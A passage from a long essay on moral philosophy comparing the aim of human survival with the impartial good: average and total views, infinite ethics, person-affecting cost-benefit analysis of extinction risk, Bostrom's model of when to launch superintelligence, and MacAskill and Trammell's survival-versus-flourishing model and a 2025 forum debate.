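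To see how this affects the value of survival, they consider ten billion people alive now, each with a wellbeing of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people, each with a wellbeing of 2, who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 50%, and the background average is 0. The table shows how much of its wellbeing the present generation should give up, by their figures, to reduce that chance by one in a billion.

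| View | Background population | Share of present wellbeing worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Total | Any | 2% |

The largest background makes survival ten million times as important on the average view. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to avoid the astronomical argument by caring about averages.

Whether the average view favours our survival depends on who else exists. If the background consists mostly of wild animals with lives near zero, almost any decent human future will raise the average. But if it consists mostly of aliens with an average wellbeing of 8, and our descendants would have 5, each descendant counts as −3. Our survival would then make the universe worse, even though everyone in it was happy, and the longer we lasted the worse it would be. This is the problem of Parfit's Egyptians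 on a much larger scale, with aliens we may never be able to observe in place of the Egyptians.

Views that put an upper limit on total value, which some people use to defend Dichotomy, don't all become additive in this way. Whether they do depends on how quickly value levels off as wellbeing increases. Suppose the value of a universe with total wellbeing W is W/(1 + W). With no background wellbeing, adding three units is 1.5 times as good as adding one. With a background of 1,000 units, it's 2.99 times as good, close to the 3 times that an additive view would give. But if value is tanh(W), which levels off faster, adding three units is 1.31 times as good as adding one with no background and only 1.15 times as good with a large one.

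Defenders of the average view could ignore the background and evaluate only the part of the universe that our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the *world* better. It also sets people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person with a wellbeing of 0 who dies before Bob chooses, or one with −1 who will still be alive afterwards. Bob will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob can ignore them and will choose the one at 6, for an average of 3 as Ann counts it. If she creates the person at −1, Bob has to count them and will choose the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1 to influence Bob, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

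### What if the universe is infinite?

The universe may also be infinite, with infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. If each happy person has a wellbeing of +1 and each miserable person has −1, their total has no definite value, because it depends on how we group them. If we pair each happy person with a miserable one, every pair adds up to zero, and so does the total. But we can also put two happy people with each miserable one without running out of either, and then every group adds up to +1 and the total is infinite.

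Counting only good things doesn't help, because adding one more to an infinite number leaves it infinite. As *Infinities in ethics* puts it, there will be infinitely many whales whether or not you save the whales. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) examines this problem, known as infinitarian paralysis, in which no finite amount of good we do seems to improve the world. Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2022) points out that this is awkward for longtermists, whose case depends on the future being vast. If the future is infinite, many of the theories that support longtermism seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

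The obvious fix is to compare only what differs between two options. If saving a whale changes nothing else, the world with the extra whale is better by one whale's life. This works well when our choices make only a finite difference, and it restores something like the total view, since the rest of the universe is the same either way. It fails if our choices affect infinitely many lives, as they would if our descendants could last forever.

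*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists the main ways philosophers have proposed to handle such cases. Bostrom considered hyperreal numbers, an extended number system in which an infinite number plus one is larger than the original. We'd still have to decide which infinite number to assign to each world, and that usually depends on the order in which we add things up. Another approach restricts the sum to a bounded region, which brings back the question of why the rest shouldn't count. A third, limit-discounting, gives later times slightly less weight and compares worlds as the discount approaches zero.

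The leading proposal is expansionism, in which we start from a point, add up the value inside a sphere around it, and let the sphere grow. If one option's total moves ahead of another's by some amount and stays ahead, that option is better. A commenter on *On infinite ethics* says this treats the universe as the limit of finite ones.

Expansionism ranks many infinite outcomes sensibly, but it makes location matter. Imagine an endless line of planets, each with one person at +1 or −1. If two happy planets follow each miserable one, the running total rises forever. If we move the same people so that two miserable planets follow each happy one, it falls forever. Nobody's life has changed, yet expansionism ranks the first arrangement as infinitely better. The starting point can matter too. If everyone to the left is happy and everyone to the right is miserable, the total is zero when we count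 outward from the middle, +20 when we start ten planets to the left, and −20 when we start ten planets to the right. This is hard to reconcile with an impartial good, which should count everyone equally wherever they live.

Bostrom found that such modifications were only partly effective and had severe side effects. One is fanaticism, in which any chance of an infinite good, however small, outweighs every finite good. Fanaticism would favour survival if an endless future could only be good, since only survivors can have one. But if there is also some chance that they would be miserable forever, the expected value of survival is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined. Ignoring the infinite possibilities is also a problem, because someone who is almost certain that the universe is infinite would then base every decision on the unlikely hypothesis that it is finite.

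So we can still rank many of our options by what is best over all time and space, though perhaps not all of them. An endless civilisation with a total wellbeing of 5 per century is better than one with 4, because its running total gets further ahead forever, even though both sums are infinite. If the running totals of two futures keep overtaking each other, expansionism doesn't rank them. The survival aim avoids this problem because the chance of surviving the next thousand years is a finite number even in an infinite universe. Where we can't rank options by the impartial good, the two aims can't agree on which is best. Using survival to choose between those options would assume that the aims converge, which is what defenders of convergence need to show.

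## Do the interests of people alive now point the same way?

Many people want humanity to survive because they don't want to die or lose the people they love. Anyone with these concerns has a reason to reduce extinction risk, whatever they think about the value of future lives.

If the risk in the next few decades is high, the interests of people alive now may be reason enough to reduce it. Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2031 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2052. If that AI is unaligned, it could kill most of the people now reading about it. Projects to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars also mostly deal with the next 10 to 30 years. Alexander concludes that longtermists and thoughtful people who care only about the next century rarely disagree in practice.

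Alexander has to invent a case where longtermists and people concerned only with the present generation would disagree. In it, we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to the present generation, but a longtermist would much prefer to try to prevent the war. Alexander doubts that real choices look like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost around $30 million to save through the best global health charities. He thinks spending $30 million on preventing extinction would probably reduce the risk by more than one in a million.

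Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumes a much higher price. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis supposes that extinction risk is 0.01% a year, or 100 in a million, and that $1 billion would lower it to 99 in a million for one year. That saves an expected 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each. When he treats the inputs as uncertain, the average cost is $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

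Lewis's price for reducing extinction risk compares well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries, but badly with the best global health programmes. He says we should be suspicious if reducing extinction risk turned out to be the most cost-effective option on a person-affecting view as well. A commenter assumed, more optimistically, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion of research would lower this to 9.9%. That works out at $125 per life, far below the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life with malaria nets. So whether reducing extinction risk is the best way to help people alive now depends on how high the risk is and how much it costs to reduce. At Lewis's price, someone who cares only about existing people should fund malaria nets, while someone who accepts the total view and expects a vast, good future should still fund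 work to reduce extinction risk.

### What should a government pay?

Governments often put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose people will pay an average of $1,000 each to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together, 10,000 people would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life.

The United States has about 330 million people. If a programme reduced everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its value to them would be

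0.001 × 330,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

or $10,000 per person. This counts nobody outside the country and nobody who isn't yet born.

Shulman and Thornley (2024) make a more cautious version of this calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

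They then list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect ten years of these measures to cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might leave four ninths of people alive, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, a share worth $517 billion.

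The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar, because the whole programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of a thousand worlds like ours, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. On their other cautious assumptions, the programme is not worth its cost to living Americans if the reduction is below about 0.08 points.

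The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. In a book on catastrophes, the judge Richard Posner valued a life at only $50,000, based on what people pay to avoid very unlikely causes of death. At that value, the $3.3 trillion would shrink to $16.5 billion. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises Posner's analysis as fragile and notes that he put the cost of human extinction at $300 trillion, then doubled it as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. The doubling makes all future generations together count as much as the people alive now. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives, they would count more than a million times as much.

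### Where does the agreement stop?

The interests of people alive now justify only limited spending on preventing extinction. Suppose a $1 trillion programme would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. It would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion at $10 million each, so Americans who cared only about themselves should reject it. But if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, it would save a trillion lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley think that a government that counted future lives in this way might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and that voters would soon vote it out.

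They still expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Most of the best projects for longtermists also pass the cost-benefit test, and each project leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second. Either alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25. Their conclusion is plausible while governments spend so little on these risks, but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of project.

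Nuclear war is one case where the priorities differ. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1%. Suppose one project would halve both risks, and another, for the same money, would cut the 3% risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens by a tenth. The nuclear project would reduce the chance of a war that would kill billions by 2.5 percentage points, but existential risk by only 0.05 points. The pandemic project would reduce existential risk by 0.3 points. People alive now should probably prefer the nuclear project and longtermists the pandemic project, although a nuclear war could also leave humanity more vulnerable to later dangers.

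Refuges are a clearer case. Suppose a shelter would keep 10,000 people alive and able to rebuild after a catastrophe that killed everyone else. If there is a 1% chance that we will need it, it saves 100 present lives in expectation, worth $1 billion. It also has a 1% chance of saving all future generations, which amounts to 10¹⁴ lives in expectation on Bostrom's figure. A government that counted only people alive now would rather spend a few billion dollars on saving a larger number of them.

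Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each to protect the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. This would narrow the gap, but only because some citizens already care about more than their own generation.

How much saving a life counts can also depend on when it is saved. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved in 200 years counts about 1/370 as much as one saved today. If only people who exist now count, the later life doesn't count at all. Lewis points out that on this view even a ten-year delay makes a project less valuable, because some of the people it would have saved will have died and their replacements don't count. Other person-affecting views count everyone who will exist regardless of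 what we do, so they imply that it would be wrong to plant a bomb with a thousand-year timer. But they give no weight to the further generations that an explosion would prevent.

MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between the two groups was "a very fragile state of affairs". People who had learned to take AI seriously for their own sake might notice how much they could gain from it and decide the risk was worth taking.

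### When should existing people want superintelligence?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if we care only about people already alive. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for disease and ageing.

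His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, if all goes well, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, about 0.07% a year, which gives them around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

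which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% figure is the risk at which launching and never launching are equally good, not a risk that anyone should accept if they can reduce it by waiting. In Bostrom's second model they can. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances, while people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

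t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The reasoning is simple. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of people their chance at a much longer life, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research adds more than that to the chance of success. The table gives the best wait in years.

| Risk reduction per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
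|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The wait is often short when research is fast enough to finish soon, and also when it is too slow to be worth waiting for.

The impartial answer can be very different. On the total view, if the future would be vast and good, the chance that humanity gets there matters most, and "Astronomical Waste" argued that even long delays matter little by comparison. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and everything else has a 0.1% chance per year of causing extinction, then waiting 29 years, until the risk from AI is about 0.9%, maximises humanity's chance of a successful launch. The table compares the two choices.

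| Launch after | Expected remaining years for a person alive now | Chance that humanity reaches a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,121 | 81% |
| 29 years | 692 | 96% |

Waiting 29 years for a safer launch would give humanity a much better chance of survival, but about half of the people now alive would die before the launch could benefit them. Someone who cares about existing people can therefore accept a large risk of extinction without being reckless or confused about the probabilities.

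The impartial view doesn't always favour a long wait. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best wait falls to eight years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always make us safer. Presumably a technique that halves the risk could persuade someone to go ahead.

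### How robust is the result?

Bostrom also considers discounting future years by 3% a year, which raises the best wait in the example from 8 months to 2.6 years because later centuries count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. He adds that people may value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. With a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, the limit in the first model falls from 97% to about 93%.

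Safety research may also progress faster once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch. Bostrom therefore finds that it's often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes or creating a control apparatus that becomes totalitarian. Someone pursuing the impartial good should also worry about these dangers.

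Existing people's interests also differ. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and, for simplicity, that each person's death rate is constant. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should then want to wait about 13 years, while an 80-year-old with eight years left should want to launch at once. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off would usually favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

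He also says the risk in his model can be read as the expected share of people who die. A launch that is certain to kill half of humanity then counts the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. For an individual who doesn't know which half they are in, the two are equally dangerous. But only the second could end humanity, and that difference mattered most to Parfit.

### Do people want only longer lives?

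In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. They want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue. Someone who dies at 80 and leaves grandchildren has lost less, by their own standards, than someone who dies along with everyone else. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours haste. His reply seems right about families, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. Scheffler thought that much of the point of our own lives depends on there being people after us.

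It's hard to know how strong that wish is. One reader pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policies as evidence that people care mostly about those already alive. Another replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a reasonable moral outlook, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also thinks the paper alone doesn't support any particular policy.

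In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper's apparent support for accelerating AI abhorrent. He is 58, so under the model he has less time to wait than most people, but he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. Suppose a launch has a 70% chance of giving everyone 1,400 good years, a 20% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of 1,400 years of inescapable servitude. If a year of servitude is as bad as a normal year is good, the launch is worth 840 good years in expectation, which is still more than the 40 years people would have without it. If servitude is ten times as bad, the expected value is −420. We can't tell which case we are in from a model that counts only death and success.

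The gain itself may be smaller than it looks if, as some people think, a life of about 70 years is complete and later years add little. Bostrom replies that old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that they valued their time highly even in poor health, but it doesn't show how much they would value living to 1,000.

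### Could longer lives make it easier to wait?

The result depends on people having no other way to avoid dying of old age. If anti-ageing treatments doubled the average remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the example with a 20% initial risk would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years. Bostrom notes that the treatments wouldn't have to be available yet. If we were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now.

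Cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later, could have a similar effect. One reader remarked that Bostrom's first model makes a better case for cryonics than for superintelligence. A 5% chance of revival for 1,400 years gives 70 expected years, more than the 40 that the average person has left, and nobody else has to risk their life for it. Bostrom thinks there is at least a somewhat decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He expects longevity medicine to be easier to spread, though progress on it has been slow.

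Lewis cites enthusiasts for cryonics and anti-ageing research as people whose conclusions are suspiciously convenient. They already want to live longer, and then claim that the research is also among the best ways to do good. The timing argument gives them a new reason, because people who expect to live for centuries can wait for safer AI. But this reason supports treatments that reach billions of people before anyone can launch superintelligence, which is much harder than extending a few lives. On the total view, longer lives may also partly replace new ones if the Earth can support only so many people at a time. Dictators would live longer too, which would make it easier to lock in bad values. To use the timing argument to defend ageing research on impartial grounds, an enthusiast would have to show that spending another billion dollars on it would reduce the chance of a disastrous launch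 more than spending the same money on AI safety.

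## Would the two aims spend the next unit of effort alike?

Someone with a grant to give or a career to choose has to compare projects that make survival more likely with projects that make the future better if we survive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, offers a simple model for doing this. (It is also the source of the formula for aliens discussed earlier.)

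MacAskill and Trammell accept longtermism, so they concentrate on effects after 2100. The expected value of the long-term future is then roughly

P(we survive this century) × P(we survive later centuries, if we survive this one) × V

where V is the expected value of the future if we survive throughout. Futures in which we get through this century but die out soon afterwards count as roughly zero, because they miss nearly all of the time available. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that nothing we do now affects the middle term. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, so it can't change which option is best, and they drop it. This leaves

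expected value ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss, as a share of the best feasible future. A near-total loss means ending up within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

S therefore differs from the chance that humans survive. An AI takeover that filled the universe with paperclips would lower S even if the AI systems kept a few humans alive. A future of astronomical suffering would count as survival with negative value, so the risk of such a future lowers F.

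The model is meant for cases where F is positive, since otherwise raising S would do harm. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. The assumption about later centuries isn't strictly true. MacAskill and Trammell think relaxing it would favour work on F, because projects that protect later centuries would resemble work on F more than work on S.

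### How much is a point of each worth?

If S is 80% and F is 10%, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point makes it worth 0.081, and raising F by one point makes it worth 0.088, a gain eight times as large. In general, a point of F is worth S/F times as much as a point of S. With these numbers, working on F is better if the same effort would raise F by more than an eighth as many points as it would raise S.

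MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares of each problem. S falls short of its maximum by 20 points, so closing 1% of that gap raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002 of the value of the best feasible future. F falls short by 90 points, so closing 1% of that gap raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for solving each problem completely, since perfect survival would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future and perfect flourishing would add 72%. As MacAskill points out in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating existential risk this century.

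The table gives the results for the range of estimates that they consider reasonable.

| S | F | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from one more point of F | Ratio | Gain from cutting the shortfall in S by 1% | Gain from cutting the shortfall in F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
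| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

In the last row, MacAskill and Trammell's published gains from cutting the shortfalls are 0.0001 and 0.9801, both 100 times too large. Solving 1% of a problem can't be worth 98% of the best feasible future. The errors cancel, so the ratio of 9,801 is right. Allowing for their uncertainty, they estimate that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

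The ratio in the last column is the odds of surviving divided by the corresponding odds for F:

[S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]

With S at 80% and F at 10%, this ratio is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. It exceeds 1 whenever S is higher than F. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* quotes a forecast of 4% for extinction from the prediction site Metaculus, and Ord's 16% for existential risk this century. With F at 10%, a 4% risk gives a ratio of 216 and a 16% risk gives 47. The same piece makes an exception for readers who think catastrophe is very likely. At the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance that AI will wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90% if nobody stops it. But if F is 10%, even a 90% risk only makes the two problems equally large, so the comparison depends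 more on F being low than on catastrophe being unlikely.

F also depends on how good we think the best feasible future is. If we learned that it was twice as good as we had thought, but our expectations for the actual future stayed the same, F would fall from 10% to 5% and the ratio would rise from 36 to 76. No project would become more useful, and closing 1% of the gap would take about twice as much improvement as before. We therefore learn little from the size of the gap until we know how much of it a given effort would close.

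### Which worlds need saving?

The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on what a world that needed saving would do afterwards, as Trammell argued in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways.

MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely possibilities. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. Now suppose we learn that our work has prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that our world is badly run is then

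(0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

and the expected value of F is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. So preventing the catastrophe is worth only about a fifth of what the average suggested. (The drop is really a little larger. F is the value of the future *if* we survive, and well-run worlds survive more often, so its starting value should be about 12%.)

This doesn't apply equally to every way of raising S. The example assumes that our work prevents the same share of catastrophes in both worlds. If that share is 5%, the risk falls from 38% to 36.1% in the badly run world but only from 2% to 1.9% in the well-run one, so nearly all of the protection goes to the world with less value to protect. A defence against asteroids might instead lower the risk by the same number of percentage points in both worlds, and then the average of 10% would be the right figure. But most of the risk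 this century comes from people, and how well they run the world affects both that risk and what happens afterwards.

The correction could be even larger. MacAskill and Trammell note that dangerous worlds may also contain more threats and more risk of astronomical suffering. F could then be positive on average but negative in the worlds we save. Those worlds may also face more danger in later centuries, so they may not survive for long even if we save them now.

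MacAskill and Trammell also give an example in which the correction goes the other way. We don't know how much an ideal program could do with a given amount of computing power. If it could do a great deal, AI systems may become dangerous sooner, which makes a takeover more likely, but a good civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Preventing a takeover would then tend to save worlds that could hold more value. They think this effect is probably weaker, though they accept that this is debatable. They see no comparable reason to expect S to be low in the worlds where we raise F.

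### Can anyone improve the far future on purpose?

Effort does more good when the problem is larger (scale), when fewer people already work on it (neglectedness), and when extra work solves more of it (tractability). Multiplying these three factors gives the value of a little more effort.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that F is 10 to 100 times as neglected as S. Most people don't want to die, and by the previous section's estimate, Americans alone would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a small risk of extinction. Governments may spend much more on survival once the dangers are obvious. By contrast, there is hardly any demand for making good use of distant galaxies, or for ensuring that an AI system that kills us goes on to create something worthwhile. Popular causes can also have neglected parts. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but few work on preventing military coups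 that rely on AI.

The same lack of demand makes F harder to work on, and MacAskill and Trammell guess that it is 10 to 100 times less tractable than S. They give several reasons:

- A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on AI alignment, but rights for digital minds and rules for space need laws and often treaties.
- People may oppose some of the work out of self-interest. They might want to deny digital minds any rights, even if granting them would be better in the long run.
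- Some of the problems will arise only after AI has become very powerful. By then AI systems may be doing most of the work on them, and what we do now may turn out to be irrelevant.
- New fields take years to produce results. If artificial general intelligence arrives in less than about three years, work that starts now may be too late.

They conclude that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, which leaves the difference in scale. If we multiply their guesses, another unit of effort does between 10 and 1,000 times as much good when spent on F. Yet they claim only that F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". MacAskill says tractability keeps him from being more confident, and he considers it the strongest argument against his view.

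David Manheim makes that argument in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025). He says we know the most plausible causes of extinction and have some idea how to prevent them, if only by not causing them. But the possible futures after survival are open-ended, and nobody has a record of steering a complex civilisation over thousands of years. Most attempts would make some futures better and others worse, and we don't know how likely each future is.

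MacAskill and Trammell give a general argument that tractability can't be extremely low. They suppose that each doubling of the resources for a problem solves the same share of it. If the share is 10%, the problem is moderately tractable. If it's 100%, one doubling solves the whole problem, which must be rare for a large and neglected problem. If it's 1%, solving a tenth of the problem takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. They think most problems we can make any progress on fall within this hundredfold range.

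This leaves out Manheim's point that we might move things in the wrong direction. Suppose a project will either raise or lower F by one point. If we are 55% sure that it will raise F, the expected gain is a tenth of a point, and if we are 50.5% sure, it's a hundredth. A hundredfold advantage in scale would disappear if we were almost completely unsure whether our efforts would raise or lower F. Work on survival has the same problem in principle, since a safety technique can encourage recklessness. But it's usually easier to tell whether, for example, a stockpile of masks will make people more or less likely to die.

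In the discussion of Manheim's post, Tyler John replied that we could build powerful AI agents with goals we understand. He argued that because these agents would never die and would have no rivals, their goals would determine what happens in the part of the universe we can reach. Shiller made the more general point that technology will help us design institutions that perpetuate themselves. Manheim answered that giving powerful agents well-understood goals is just AI alignment, which most people would classify as preventing extinction. He is right about the label, but his answer concedes that at least one way of shaping the far future may be tractable. He also doubted that anyone would manage it, and expected powerful agents with simple goals to be a disaster.

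John also argued that anyone who thinks preventing extinction is very valuable must have some idea of what the survivors will do, and we may be able to change some of what influences them. Manheim replied that people can want to prevent extinction without being utilitarians or longtermists. That's true, but it doesn't answer John's argument for someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the impartial good.

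Nick Laing, another commenter, thought that deliberate efforts to improve the future had mostly succeeded through concrete changes at the time, such as abolishing slavery or giving women the vote. These examples show that people can improve the world for a century or two, but they can't show that the effects will last for millions of years, so defenders of work on F rely on the possibility of lock-in. At the symposium, MacAskill said lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely.

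MacAskill and Trammell find the history of work on AI risk more persuasive than any general argument. They were once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were only about two organisations to fund. Research and new organisations then made the field tractable. They expect the same to happen with F, and suggest working on small, early versions of the problems. We can't yet divide up other star systems, for example, but governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids.

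This is encouraging, but it comes from people who know their field because it grew, and fields that stayed intractable have fewer people to write about them. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) accepts that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available, and that nobody has yet examined its suggestions in depth. The evidence is too thin to support moving most of the money, but it does support paying some people to find out what would work, since very little work exists and even a small chance of finding something useful would be valuable.

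### The debate of March 2025

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on this choice. Participants debated the statement that work "on the margin" does more good by lowering the risk of "our" extinction than by making the futures in which we survive more valuable (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Toby Tremlett, who organised the week, explained in *Announcing* (2025) that "on the margin" meant the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two, and that "our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life.

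Readers voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, the round-up that followed, shows the final vote only as an image, but many voters gave their reasons in *Discussion Thread* (2025).

Those who agreed with the statement mostly cited tractability. Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and others said much the same. Tremlett added that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, so he was reluctant to do more than make sure there is a future. Kenneth Diao objected that if people's visions are so unreliable, the future will probably be bad, which weakens the case for preventing extinction too.

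MacAskill tries to avoid Tremlett's worry by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without anyone deciding now what those are. Such a society would face little existential risk, contain many moral outlooks, and make its major decisions thoughtfully. This is less presumptuous than a blueprint for utopia, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a thoughtful decision.

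Voters on the other side had more varied reasons. Shiller pointed out that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another reader objected that nearly every political movement tries to improve the future, and Shiller replied that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past fifty years. Zach Groff thought that survival was good in expectation but not robustly so, and that improving the future was more robustly good if we could do it. Several voters expected the future to be bad on our present course.

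Ozzie Gooen, who had mixed feelings, worried that work on F can be a competition for control. If utilitarians secure an extra 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else has 5% less, but hardly anyone loses when we prevent a pandemic. This difference is a reason to prefer the parts of F that many people would welcome, such as preventing dictatorship, and helps explain why it is easier to find allies for work on survival.

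Robi Rahman suggested working on survival first and leaving improvements for later, because dangerous technologies may be most likely to kill us soon after their invention. But he acknowledged that the technology most likely to kill us is superintelligent AI, and that its arrival may also settle whose values shape the future.

The debate was partly about the meaning of "extinction". The statement concerned total extinction, which an AI takeover would not necessarily cause. On that definition, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. If F is 10%, eliminating a 1% risk would be worth no more than raising F to 10.1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return higher, at 1% to 5%. This could happen if, for example, a catastrophe killed humans and most other mammals and no intelligent species ever evolved again.

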